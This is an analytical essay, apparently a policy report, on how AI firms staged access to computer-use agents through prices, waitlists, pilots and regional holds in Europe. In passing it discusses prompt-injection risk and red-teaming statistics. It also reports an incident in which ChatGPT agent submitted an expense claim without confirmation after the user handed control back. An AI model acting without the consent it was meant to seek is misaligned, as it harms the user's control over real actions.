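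Cost does not fully explain the timing. On the day it launched Dots, OpenAI already had GPT-6.1 Sol, which offered developers nearly the intelligence of GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. OpenAI said that computer use was one of Sol's strengths. The company could have run Dots on Sol and opened them to Plus subscribers sooner. It chose the larger model, perhaps because an agent that works unattended needs the most reliable model available, or because OpenAI wanted to see which tasks people set before deciding which ones a smaller model could handle.

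On 29 October, OpenAI doubled the amount of Work and Codex that its $100 and $500 subscribers could use. It also cancelled a cut to the $200 plan that it had announced a month before. OpenAI would not have done this days before telling reporters how demanding Dots were if it had no computing power to spare. It seems more likely that it had some capacity and preferred to use it for subscribers who paid at least $100, in which case "too expensive" means too expensive for what a Plus subscriber pays.

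The way OpenAI metered Dots supports this reading. For the first month, use of a dot did not count towards a subscriber's allowance, and the company said it would set terms afterwards. It controlled the total cost by limiting how many people it admitted, and let each of them use Dots fairly freely. This was a sensible way to find out how much work people would give an agent without a limit, which a company needs to know before it sets one for a much larger group.

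OpenAI's finances gave it reason to be careful. It expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and was struggling to raise $20 billion from investors, according to reports that Forlini cites. But pressure from competitors could have sped up the move to Plus, whatever the models cost.

The efficiency gains also meant that some of the learning OpenAI described might not carry over from Pro to Plus. Pro subscribers first tested Dots running entirely on GPT-6 Astra. The version that reached Plus also used cheaper models, one of which had been handling tasks for about a month while others had been out for two weeks. Different models make different mistakes, and one may follow a planted instruction that another ignores. As with ChatGPT agent in 2025, part of what OpenAI released to the larger group was newer than most of the testing.

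### Grok Bot's limits, Meta's free agent and Google's Mac agent

SpaceX let demand for its agent, Grok Bot, grow before dealing with the cost. Grok Bot, which browses websites, drafts emails and processes invoices, came out in August 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Grok Bot is growing fast* that it had 800,000 paid weekly users by October, twice as many as in September. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, told investors on 20 October that he had never seen a product grow faster and that people were using it more each week.

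On 1 November a user complained to Musk on X that their allowance had run out four days early. Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". Forlini took this to mean that SpaceX was giving the agent less computing power, so that users reached their limits sooner.

These users were already paying, so charging for access had not been enough to solve the problem. A flat subscription attracts people who expect to use a product heavily, and an agent's heaviest users can cost many times more to serve than the average user. The company's costs rise with the number of users multiplied by how much each one uses the agent, and both were rising.

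SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Musk said he aimed to divide computing power equally between those customers and the company's own AI products. SpaceX cannot rent out the capacity that Grok Bot uses, so the agent has to earn more than the cost of its electricity and hardware.

Tightening the limits later gave more people an agent sooner than OpenAI's approach did, but it harms those who have come to depend on the agent. An agent that reaches its limit may stop with half of a firm's invoices processed, which is more disruptive than a chatbot leaving a question unanswered. People who never had access miss the agent's benefits, but they have not rearranged their work around it.

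Meta's agent, Muse, is free to use and attracted 10 million users in the weeks after its launch on 8 September. Muse is also expensive to run. Meta plans to cover the cost by taking a cut of the purchases Muse makes, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts in October that the company expected to make Muse ten times more efficient over the next year. A company with high computing costs therefore has to find the money somewhere, but it does not have to put its agent on an expensive plan. A profitable company can build an audience while it waits for a cheaper model. OpenAI, which was still looking for investors, had less room to do that.

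Google followed an order closer to OpenAI's with its agent for Mac computers, offering it on the expensive Ultra plan before extending it to cheaper plans in November 2026. It had released computer-use models to developers under a preview label, without requiring an expensive subscription. Charging by use probably explains much of the difference. Developers pay for all of a long task, so Google has less reason to exclude those who spend little. An unusually busy agent loses the company the most money on consumer plans, because their price is fixed.

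### What a price selects for

A high price reliably keeps the group of users small. Even after Dots expanded to Plus, most ChatGPT users did not have access. OpenAI reported more than 100 million paying subscribers in December, against 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. About one weekly user in twelve pays, and some of those are on Go, which does not include Dots. When only Pro and Business Premium subscribers had Dots, an attacker could reach far fewer logged-in accounts through one.

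Subscribers to the highest-priced plan are also eager, as OpenAI observed, which makes them useful testers. Somebody who pays $100 or $200 a month is likely to give the agent plenty of work and to complain when it fails. A company can learn more about long and complicated tasks from a thousand such subscribers than from a thousand people who try the agent once.

Eager users may be less careful than others. An enthusiast who wants an agent to run their life will connect their email, calendar and bank accounts. Suppose a high price keeps out 90% of potential users, but those who remain connect twice as many accounts each. The number of exposed accounts still falls, but by 80% rather than 90%. People who can afford the top plan may also have more money in the accounts they connect.

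Fowler, the Washington Post columnist whose agent bought the eggs, overlooked his saved credit cards even though he writes about technology for a living and had access to Operator when only Pro subscribers did.

A price does even less to exclude people with bad intentions. A fraud ring that expects to make thousands of dollars can treat $200 as a business expense. The fee does make getting caught slightly more expensive, because OpenAI can revoke a user's access for repeated violations and the user would have to buy a new Pro subscription. This deterrent doesn't apply to prompt injection, since the attacker never needs a subscription.

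A high price keeps out novices, the people a company most needs to hear from before it lowers the price. A less experienced user may click through a confirmation message that a power user would read and understand. OpenAI's November 2026 test on selected Plus accounts improved on its 2025 release because it gave Dots to some of the people who would get them next. But the full opening came twelve days after the first reports of the test, which was little time to find rare problems.

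Companies can also select for careful customers in ways other than price, such as leaving agents off by default. When OpenAI did this with Dots for Enterprise customers, somebody in each organisation had to decide to turn them on, and could first ask which accounts the agents would reach and who would be responsible for them. A monthly fee doesn't select for that kind of deliberate decision. Since 2 December, Dots have been on by default for Enterprise customers.

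## Waitlists, tester programs and small pilots

A company can also make people apply for an agent and then decide when each applicant gets access. Google, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have done this, usually alongside a paid tier.

### How a queue works

A company first decides who may join. Anthropic's August 2025 waitlist for its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, was open only to subscribers to its premium Max plan. Perplexity's waitlist for its Comet browser was for people without its most expensive plan, because subscribers to that plan already had access.

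The company can then choose applicants in order of arrival, at random or by type of user, and it need not tell them which method it used. When Perplexity brought Comet to Android phones, it favoured heavy users of its Android app and subscribers to its Pro or Max plan, according to ICAI's *Perplexity's Comet Browser Gears Up for Android Launch as AI Browsing Accelerates*.

The company lets people in by adding their accounts to a list of permitted users on its servers, and it can add ten accounts or a hundred thousand with about the same effort. A queue of 100,000 takes almost two years to clear at 1,000 people a week, but only ten days at 10,000 people a day. The company can call both a waitlist, so readers can infer very little from the word about how many people will soon have the agent.

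Between batches, the company can replace the model, add a confirmation step, block a category of websites or cut each user's allowance. Early users often have to accept such changes at short notice. On the waitlist form for two features of *Claude Managed Agents*, a service for developers, Anthropic warns that it may make changes that break customers' software and give customers as little as a week to adapt.

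The company can also stop admitting people, which is much easier than withdrawing an agent from people who already depend on it. However, a long queue puts pressure on the company to keep admitting people, because every week of delay disappoints more of them, and some may try a competitor's agent.

A pilot's cap on users also limits how many accounts an attacker can reach. If 1,000 people each connect five accounts to an agent, an attacker can reach at most 5,000 accounts through it, however badly the agent behaves. A waitlist alone sets no such limit. Companies often fill a pilot from a waitlist, and the limit then lasts only until the company raises the cap.

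### Project Mariner: from chosen testers to a subscription benefit

Google began with the most closed arrangement of the three companies. In December 2024 it gave Project Mariner, a browser agent, to people it called trusted testers, who ran it through an experimental Chrome extension. Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the tab the user had open, and it asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as purchases. According to Slashdot's software directory, there was a waitlist for later testing.

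The journalist Reed Albergotti, who saw Mariner demonstrated at Google's headquarters, attributed the restriction to the company's cautious approach to releasing products (Albergotti, 2024, *Google reveals new AI capabilities built on top of its Gemini 2.0*). Google gave a similar explanation in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, writing that agents raise many questions about safety and security and that it was therefore taking "an exploratory and gradual approach". It was still training Mariner to prioritize the user's instructions over any planted by an attacker. Google did not name a test result or a date that would lead to wider access.

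Google widened access to Mariner in May 2025, when it launched AI Ultra, a new top-priced plan. It listed Mariner among the plan's benefits, alongside early access to its Gemini assistant in Chrome and a YouTube Premium subscription. The plan's launch seems to have prompted the change, since Google presented Mariner as a reason to subscribe rather than as an agent that had passed a safety test.

Subscribers also got a different product from the one the first testers had used, which ran on virtual machines and could handle up to ten tasks at once. According to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*, users had to be in the United States, be at least 18 and have Ultra on a personal account, and their use was subject to available capacity. TestingCatalog's *Google expands Project Mariner access to more Ultra subscribers* (2025) reported that the rollout to subscribers was still under way on 9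 June.

On its help page, Google calls Mariner an early research prototype and warns that it might not always ask for confirmation when it should. Google told users to supervise it closely during important tasks or on sites with sensitive data. This advice is reasonable for one task in one tab, but nobody can closely watch ten tasks at once.

Google apparently never opened Mariner to a cheaper plan. In March 2026 it moved some of the team to higher-priority projects, according to The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI*. It shut Mariner down on 4 May, almost 17 months after the first testers got access. APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026) repeated a report that there had been no warning.

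Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) gave two likely reasons for the shutdown, neither of which has much to do with safety. Agents that work from screenshots need a lot of computing power and can be slow, and users had moved towards tools such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, which can edit files and write programs.

The technology behind Project Mariner outlasted the product. Google DeepMind had promised on its *Project Mariner* page to bring Mariner's computer-use abilities to developers, and it released a computer-use model to them in October 2025. A programmer in Canada could then build a browser agent on Google's technology, while Mariner itself still required a US address and an Ultra subscription. The restrictions on Mariner therefore did little to contain the underlying capability.

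### Claude for Chrome: a cap that lasted three weeks

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome (later renamed Claude in Chrome) with 1,000 Max subscribers admitted from a waitlist. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* explained that internal tests could not reproduce the full variety of users' requests, the sites they visit and the forms malicious text takes in practice. Even with safeguards on, about one in nine test attacks had succeeded.

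Anthropic came closer than Google to publishing a condition for widening access. It wrote that it would expand access gradually as it developed stronger safety measures, and that it wanted to get the agent's attack success rates "much closer to zero" before making it more widely available. This identified what had to improve, but Anthropic gave no target figure, so outsiders could not tell whether 5% would be low enough or whether the company was waiting for 0.5%.

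The table combines the dates in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) with the later announcement of general availability.

| Date | Who had access | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks, which continue while the user works in another tab |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | A new default model and work across several tabs |
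| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and plans that the agent can finish without asking again |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | Recorded workflows, and controls for administrators |
| By late August 2026 | All paid plans, now without the beta label | Automatic approval of actions that a classifier judges safe |

Anthropic kept the cap at 1,000 for 21 days, then raised it and emptied the waitlist within 13 days. Expanding from the pilot to every paid plan took less than four months.

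Safety explains the later steps better than the early ones. In September, Anthropic announced the larger groups together with new features and did not report a lower attack success rate. In November, it credited better resistance to prompt injection. By the time Anthropic published *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, almost no test attacks succeeded against its recent models with all the safeguards on, and the company wrote that these defences gave it the confidence to drop the label. Anthropic may have considered the September groups part of the pilot, in which case its condition did not yet apply to them. But 10,000 people is ten times the number it had announced three weeks earlier.

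As OpenAI had done with ChatGPT agent, Anthropic made its agent more powerful while widening access. The first thousand users tested an agent that needed more supervision than the one all Max subscribers received in November. Anthropic changed the default model on 29 September and again on 15 October, so even users who stayed throughout did not test the same version for long. If incidents had risen in October, the company would have had to work out whether new users, new features or the new model had caused the increase.

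A company could avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time. It could give the existing agent to a larger group and watch for a few weeks before adding scheduled tasks. That would be slower, and features such as scheduled tasks help persuade people to try an agent.

### Comet: a queue for capacity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent that can do tasks such as shopping and handling email. Its beta began in May 2025 on Apple's newer Macs and reached Windows in June. On 9 July Perplexity released Comet to subscribers on its $200-a-month Max plan and said it would invite people on the waitlist over the summer. TechRepublic reported in *AI-Powered Browser Comet From Perplexity Launches 'To Amplify Our Intelligence'* that the new users would also receive a few invitations to share. Manus, another agent released that year, also used invitation codes.

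When users can invite others, the company gives up some control over who gets in and how quickly. Suppose it admits 1,000 people, every user, including those invited later, gets three invitations, and all the invitations are used. There would be 4,000 users after one round, 13,000 after two and 40,000 after three. The company can stop this at any time by issuing no more invitations.

Capacity was the main reason for the queue. Perplexity staged the release to manage demand and keep the service stable, and it was watching the load from Max subscribers before admitting others, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity begins Comet rollout for Max users with invite-only access to follow* (2025). In the launch posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Comet Browser Launched* (2025), the company and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, spoke of giving priority to people on the growing waitlist and did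 not mention a safety condition.

On 2 October 2025 Perplexity dropped the waitlist for its Comet browser and made it free to everyone. Perplexity said millions of people had joined the list in 84 days, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity launches Comet AI browser worldwide for free* (2025). Comet shows that a waitlist guarantees little protection, because someone who joined on 1 October, behind millions of others, could download the browser the next day.

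Srinivas said Perplexity made Comet free because it wanted to build a better internet, "and that needs to be accessible to everybody" (Davis, 2025, *An AI Company Just Made Its $200-a-Month Product Totally Free*). That reason applied equally in July, so it does not explain the timing. Perplexity may have had enough computing power by October. It may also have been worried about competition, since there were already reports in July that OpenAI would soon release a browser.

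The length of Comet's waitlist was a poor predictor of how widely people would use the browser. In March 2026, after five months of free access, Comet had 2.8 million weekly users, according to Briefly's *Google Shakes Up Its Browser Agent Team Amid OpenClaw Craze*, a summary of reporting by Wired. That is roughly the number to expect if the "millions" on the list had become users and hardly anyone else had joined them, though many of them had probably stopped using Comet by then and been replaced by others. Switching browsers takes more effort than joining a waitlist, because people have to move their bookmarks and passwords and change their habits.

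### Claude Duet: a queue with no announced end

Anthropic went back to a waitlist on 21 October 2026 for Claude Duet, an agent that watches a user's connected apps, sends a brief each morning and carries out tasks while the user is away. It checks with the user before acting on their behalf. *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes it as a research preview, starting with US subscribers on the Pro and Max plans.

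Anthropic left the Team and Enterprise plans for later, which is a little odd for a product built for professionals and small business owners, since a firm with six employees might well be on the Team plan. The delay may be because organisations need to control an agent that reads company email. Anthropic gave Team and Enterprise customers access to Claude for Chrome the same day it gave their administrators a way to block sites or turn the agent off. But it has not said that Duet is waiting for similar controls.

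Anthropic described Duet's safeguards: Duet never sees the user's passwords, a new classifier checks each message for leaks of sensitive information, and an outside firm tried to break into the system. But the company does not appear to have explained why Duet needed a queue or what would end it.

Risk alone is not a convincing explanation. In March 2026 Anthropic let Pro and Max subscribers give Claude control of their own computers, according to its *Release notes* (2026). That was also a research preview, but Anthropic did not announce a waitlist for it. Two months earlier it had taken only four days to extend Cowork, its agent for office work, from Max to Pro. Both agents could seriously damage a user's files.

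Computing power may be part of the answer. Duet, like OpenAI's dots, keeps working when nobody is typing, which makes it expensive to run. It shares its usage limits with the rest of Claude, which caps the cost of serving any one subscriber. But many subscribers presumably use much less than their limit, and an agent that works all day could bring them closer to it.

There has been little news about admissions. Schoon reported on launch day that Duet was not yet widely available (Schoon, 2026, *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent*), and ten days later people still had to join the waitlist (Bonifacic, 2026, *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you*). Anthropic had noted no wider access in its release notes by 12 November, 22 days after launch. Claude for Chrome went from 1,000 users to 10,000 in 21 days.

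Anthropic announced the size of the first two groups for Claude for Chrome but has apparently not published a number for Duet. It could have admitted 500 people to Duet by now or most of the waitlist, so it is unclear whether Duet is growing more slowly. In the release notes, Anthropic announced the preview "for users on Pro and Max plans" without mentioning a queue, so a subscriber who relied on them would have expected to have Duet already.

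### Who ends up at the front of the queue

People who join a waitlist for an agent heard about it early, want it and are willing to put up with unfinished software. Many of them are probably more technical than the average subscriber. They also use the product differently. Perplexity said that people with early access to Comet began asking six to eighteen times more questions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity's Comet Browser Now Available to All*. Comet may have encouraged them to ask more, but they had also paid $200 or sought an invitation, and the browser was new to them. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how people who installed the browser in October because it was free would use it.

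Anthropic deliberately sought an unusual first group of testers, who were comfortable with Claude taking actions for them and whose computers were not set up for safety-critical or otherwise sensitive work. It advised them to start with sites they trusted and to avoid those with financial, legal or medical information, and it blocked financial services altogether. These precautions were sensible protection for the testers, but they meant that Anthropic could learn little from the pilot about what happens when an agent encounters a hostile email in a busy accountant's account.

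Keen testers can distort a company's figures even when their reports are honest. Suppose 1% of testers have a serious problem and half of them report it, which gives the company five reports per 1,000 testers. After it opens the agent to everyone, 3% of users have a serious problem, but only one in ten of them notices and reports it. The company now gets three reports per 1,000 users, 40% fewer than before, even though the rate of serious problems has tripled.

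Early users may also push an agent's design toward what suits them better than others. TestingCatalog reported that Mariner's early testers found it slow because it asked permission so often, and that even a basic Google search needed some supervision. Anthropic planned to base its permission controls partly on how pilot users wanted to work, and Claude for Chrome later asked for approval less often. Experienced users may lose little from this because they might spot a suspicious page without a prompt, but a novice could lose the only warning they would have had. However, people who see too many prompts tend to click through them unread, so fewer prompts could be safer for novices too if those that remain appear at the right moments.

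Testers drawn at random from a waitlist would resemble the rest of the waitlist, but they would all still be people who wanted to join. To hear from other users, a company could invite a random sample of subscribers who never applied, and offer help setting up the agent so that the least confident didn't drop out immediately.

None of the companies appears to have done this with these four agents. Anthropic came closest when it opened Claude for Chrome to all Max subscribers, including those who had never joined the waitlist, and then waited 24 days before adding the other paid plans. Perplexity's invitations may have reached some people who would not have applied, though these were mostly friends and colleagues of enthusiasts. Perplexity then opened Comet to everyone worldwide in a single day.

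## Regional holds in Europe and elsewhere

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have often launched agents first in the United States or left out part of Europe, regardless of how much people in the excluded regions were willing to pay.

### Who waited, and for how long

When OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, it was available only in the United States. Keegan (2025), in *OpenAI’s “Operator” is here to slowly take over your computer*, reported that Sam Altman expected it to reach other countries soon but said that the European release "will unfortunately take a while".

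On 21 February, OpenAI extended Operator to Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Brazil, India, Japan and most other places where ChatGPT was available. In a post reproduced by Ubergizmo (2025), the company said it was still working on bringing Operator to the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Liechtenstein and Iceland. Pro subscribers there got access on 13 March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025).

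The regional hold that Altman said would last "a while" lasted 49 days. In the United States, ChatGPT Plus subscribers waited more than 175 days, because OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT agent until 17 July and then gave it to Pro subscribers first. The price delayed access for much longer than the regional hold did.

ChatGPT agent had a shorter hold. When the agent launched on 17 July 2025, OpenAI did not list the UK as excluded but wrote that it was still working on access for the EEA and Switzerland. Paying subscribers in both places apparently had the agent by 1 August, when Durner last updated *ChatGPT Agent Mode*, a personal blog post about using it. OpenAI's official log, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), has no entry for the European release.

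By 2026 OpenAI was holding agents back from the UK as well. On 29 May it let Codex, its programming agent, control Windows applications, but not in the EEA, the UK or Switzerland. Fla reported in *Codex expands app features in the EEA, UK, and Switzerland* that users there got computer use on both Windows and Mac in June. OpenAI held Dots back longer than any of its other agents.

Google required a US address for Project Mariner and apparently never dropped that rule. Anthropic also started Claude Duet in the United States. Both holds excluded Canada and Japan as well as Europe, so European law cannot fully explain them.

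| Agent | Who had to wait | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | UK and most other countries outside the US | 23 January 2025 | 21 February 2025 | 29 days |
| Operator | EEA and Switzerland | 23 January 2025 | 13 March 2025 | 49 days |
| Project Mariner on the Ultra plan | Everyone outside the US | May 2025 | Apparently never lifted before Mariner closed on 4 May 2026 | About a year |
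| ChatGPT agent | EEA and Switzerland | 17 July 2025 | By 1 August 2025 | At most 15 days |
| Codex computer use on Windows | EEA, UK and Switzerland | 29 May 2026 | June 2026 | About a month at most |
| Dots on Pro plans | EEA, UK and Switzerland | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 64 days |
| Claude Duet | Everyone outside the US | 21 October 2026 | No wider release noted by 12 November | At least 22 days |

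### Business customers and the Dots hold

The Dots hold does not seem to have applied to every plan. In its release notes, OpenAI excluded the EEA, Switzerland and the UK only from Pro access. It offered Dots to Business Premium customers in "supported markets" without naming any European exceptions. Read literally, the notes mean a small firm in Berlin could have had a dot in September while a freelancer on a Pro plan waited until December.

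Forlini reported on 2 December that Dots were reaching Europe for the first time, which conflicts with the reading that European businesses already had access. The release notes are more direct evidence of OpenAI's rule, but the company may have supported Dots in fewer markets than ChatGPT. The hold on Pro is certain, and earlier access for European businesses is likely but unproven.

OpenAI had made a similar distinction before. In June 2025 it let Team, Enterprise and Edu customers worldwide connect ChatGPT's research tool to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Plus and Pro subscribers could do so only outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. The distinction also matches OpenAI's contracts, since its *Europe Terms of Use* covers individuals in those countries, while businesses have separate terms.

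Regional holds sometimes covered businesses as well. On 18 June 2026 OpenAI released Record & Replay, which lets a user demonstrate a task on a Mac so that Codex can repeat it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the company also withheld it from Business customers in the EU, the UK and Switzerland.

### The General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies across the European Economic Area (EEA), governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people. An agent's screenshot of an inbox contains information about the user and everyone whose messages are visible, most of whom have made no agreement with the AI company.

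According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the company kept the agent's screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, then took up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. A limited number of employees and contractors could view them to investigate abuse, handle legal matters or support requests, or improve the models. The agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, so users could type passwords without the agent capturing them.

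The GDPR permits this kind of processing if the company has a legal basis for each purpose, explains what it does, and collects only the data it needs. The company needs a stronger justification for sensitive information such as health records, which an agent could capture by opening an email that contains them. OpenAI is inconsistent about how it used data to improve its models. It says in one place on the page that it used content unless the user opted out, and in another that it used Plus and Pro subscribers' data only if they had opted in.

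A company must also assess any processing likely to put people at high risk before starting it. If the company cannot reduce a high risk enough, it must consult the regulator, which has up to eight weeks to give advice and can take six more in complex cases. An unfinished assessment would therefore be a good reason to delay a European launch by weeks or months. OpenAI has not said whether an unfinished assessment delayed any of its agents.

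Business customers take on more of the legal responsibility. An employer that gives its staff an agent usually decides what the data is for, which makes it the "controller" under the GDPR. The AI company is then mainly a "processor" acting on the employer's instructions. With an individual subscriber, the AI company is normally the controller. This could explain why OpenAI withheld Dots from Pro subscribers but apparently not from businesses.

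The UK kept nearly the same rules as the GDPR when it left the EU, and Switzerland has a similar law of its own. The GDPR also covers data that a company handles through an establishment in the EU, wherever its customers live. It can therefore apply directly to Swiss users of ChatGPT, because OpenAI has served individuals in the EEA and Switzerland through an Irish company since February 2024. OpenAI's American company kept responsibility for UK users. This arrangement matches the holds on Operator and ChatGPT agent, which applied to the EEA and Switzerland but not the UK, but it does not explain why the UK had to wait for Dots.

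### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules for very large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". The first six, designated in September 2023, were Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them.

A gatekeeper generally needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from separate services. If Google built an agent that read a user's Gmail and then shopped in Chrome, Google might have to redesign how the two services share information. A gatekeeper that makes an operating system must also let competitors use the same device features as its own products. If Apple gave its agent control of iPhone apps, it could have to offer rival agents similar access.

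The DMA could therefore explain a hold by Google or Apple, but it is a poor explanation for OpenAI's. An OpenAI agent that runs on another company's operating system could benefit from the DMA's access rules. The DMA does not apply in the UK or Switzerland. The UK has its own powers over dominant technology firms under a 2024 law, while Switzerland has no close equivalent.

### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses, such as manipulation that causes significant harm, began to apply on 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and, for the most capable ones, assess and reduce serious risks, among other duties. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for requiring AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI. An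 agent that writes to a landlord on a user's behalf could fall under this rule.

Stricter requirements cover "high-risk" uses such as recruitment. A general-purpose agent that orders groceries is not in this category, but a version intended for screening job applicants could be. It would then need human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy checks. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these requirements too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

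The AI Act is a weak explanation for the first two holds. Operator reached the EEA almost five months before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began, and ChatGPT agent was apparently available there by the day before they began.

The Act is not a much better explanation for the hold on Dots. Its duties on general-purpose models apply whichever product they run in, and OpenAI was already letting Pro subscribers in all supported regions use GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Withholding Dots did not release OpenAI from those duties, although the company may have wanted time to check rules that apply to the finished product. The Act does not cover a service offered only in the UK or Switzerland, and neither country has a comparable general law on AI.

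### Which explanation fits best

OpenAI gave no reason for any of these holds in its launch announcements. It said it was "still working" on access but did not describe the work. In the remark Keegan reported, Altman called the delay unfortunate but did not blame a law.

Legal review is the explanation that best fits the order in which countries got access. In February 2025 OpenAI made its agent available in Brazil, India and Japan before Iceland and Liechtenstein, two small EEA countries. OpenAI also had reason to be careful about data protection, because in 2023 Italy's regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and it took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks.

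The review seems to have been fairly routine, because OpenAI also withheld much milder features from Europe. Six days before launching Operator, OpenAI introduced a new form for telling ChatGPT how to respond, and said people in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland would get it "soon". It did much the same in March 2026 with a library of users' saved files. Holding an agent back from Europe is therefore little evidence that OpenAI considered the agent dangerous.

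OpenAI has also released an agent in Europe on the first day. It made ChatGPT Work available in all supported regions in July 2026, although subscribers on some plans waited a few days. On the same date, it withheld from Europe a feature for publishing websites made with ChatGPT. Work could later act on websites where the user had signed in, and OpenAI listed no European exclusion for that either. European law evidently did not rule out agents with access to people's accounts. If legal review did cause the other delays, OpenAI could have shortened them by starting the review earlier.

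A company can also use a hold to put public pressure on regulators. Apple withheld several features from the EU in June 2024, including one for controlling an iPhone from a Mac, and said the Digital Markets Act's access rules could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Users who go without a feature may then blame the law. OpenAI may have welcomed that effect, but there is little sign that the company sought it, since it did not name a law when it announced the holds.

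Language and payments explain very little about these regional holds. OpenAI opened Operator in Japan and South Korea before English-speaking Ireland, and withheld Dots from Pro subscribers in the UK. People in Ireland and the UK could already subscribe to ChatGPT, and an agent can usually pay with the card saved on a shop's website. European payment rules often require the cardholder to approve an online purchase, so the user may have to take over for that step, but this would not prevent a launch. Local partners matter more for some other features, such as ChatGPT's restaurant search, which offers bookings through the service Resy only in the United States.

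Limited computing capacity could have added to the delays. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed ChatGPT agent for Plus and Team subscribers because Pro subscribers were using it so heavily, according to BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High*. Leaving out Europe that month would have saved computing power. OpenAI opened Dots to Europe and to Plus subscribers on the same day, after its models had become cheaper to run.

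Legal differences explain which countries OpenAI left out more plausibly than a shortage of computing power does, though capacity may have affected how long Europe waited. Pro subscribers in Germany and Canada pay for the same service, and leaving out Liechtenstein saves almost no computing power. OpenAI's Samir Ahmed credited more efficient models for the wider release of Dots, but he was explaining access for cheaper plans and did not mention countries.

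### Whether the holds protected anyone

A hold protects people while it lasts, because an agent they cannot use cannot spend their money or leak their email. The protection would continue after release if the company used the delay to make the agent safer.

There is little evidence that OpenAI changed Operator for Europe. It announced the March release there as an extension of the same research preview, at the same address and on the same $200 plan, and did not replace the underlying model until May. It also announced no European changes to ChatGPT agent.

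Durner's account shows that ChatGPT agent still had a serious weakness after a European hold of about two weeks. Durner asked the agent to prepare a claim to the airline SWISS for expenses caused by delayed baggage. The agent read the receipts, correctly left out a crossed-out bottle of mineral water, and filled in the form. Durner then took control of the browser to review the form and closed it. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask before taking actions with real consequences, but when it regained control, it mistook this for consent and submitted the claim.

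One clear regional change came in 2026, when OpenAI extended Codex's computer use to the EEA, the UK and Switzerland but left the personalised memory feature off by default there, as Fla reported. That default limits what Codex remembers about people who never change the setting, but it does not make Codex better at resisting a planted instruction.

OpenAI launched Computer History, a related feature that records a user's activity on a Mac so that ChatGPT and Codex can refer to it, on 13 August 2026 and added the EEA, the UK and Switzerland a week later. The feature was off by default there, as it had been elsewhere from the start. OpenAI also required an administrator to enable it for European businesses, as it had already done elsewhere (*ChatGPT Business*, 2026).

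Because Dots reached Europe late, users there started with about two months of general improvements, including newer models. Subscribers elsewhere received these too.

A regional hold does more to protect people who would have used the agent than people whose data it reads. For example, a woman in Munich might email a friend in Chicago about an illness. If the friend's agent opens the email, the screenshot it takes will contain the woman's health information, even though the agent isn't available in Germany.

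Users may also get around a hold. A virtual private network can make a connection appear to come from another country, which would defeat a check based only on the user's internet address, but not necessarily one based on the billing address or the account's history. OpenAI has not published figures on how many people evaded its holds, so it is hard to say how much this mattered. For Dots, a self-employed person in Europe may also have had a legitimate route, if they could switch from Pro to Business Premium.

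The most obvious way around OpenAI's regional hold on Operator was to use another company's agent. Anthropic had already opened its API to European developers when it launched its computer-use beta in October 2024, and it announced no regional exclusion for the beta. A programmer in Berlin could therefore build an agent three months before OpenAI released Operator, and keep using it while OpenAI withheld Operator from Germany.

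The GDPR covered that programmer's agent too, but a developer who built a service for others would normally be the data controller and take on many of the duties that OpenAI had with Operator. Anthropic also left it to developers to carry out the precautions it recommended. A European who used a home-made agent during the Operator hold could have had fewer safeguards than Operator provided.

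## What companies learned about safety while access was limited

The safety case for a limited release is that an agent's failures affect fewer people, and the company can study and fix them before most people use the agent. OpenAI made this argument when it released Operator. The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the product's risks, tests and safeguards, said the company was starting with a small group "to allow close monitoring of real-world usage" and planned to strengthen the safeguards before a broader release.

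OpenAI also had reason to think that testing alone was not enough. It had recruited red teamers in 20 countries to attack Operator and find its weaknesses. Because Operator worked on the live internet, OpenAI advised them not to set tasks that could cause real harm, and some built mock websites and emails instead. The company conceded that their findings might not capture the worst that could happen.

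The weakness of this argument is that a preview finds faults by letting them happen to real users, who may lose real emails. Testing on a mock inbox avoids that risk. Exposing even a few users is therefore easier to justify when they can reveal faults that testers could not.

### Operator's test results

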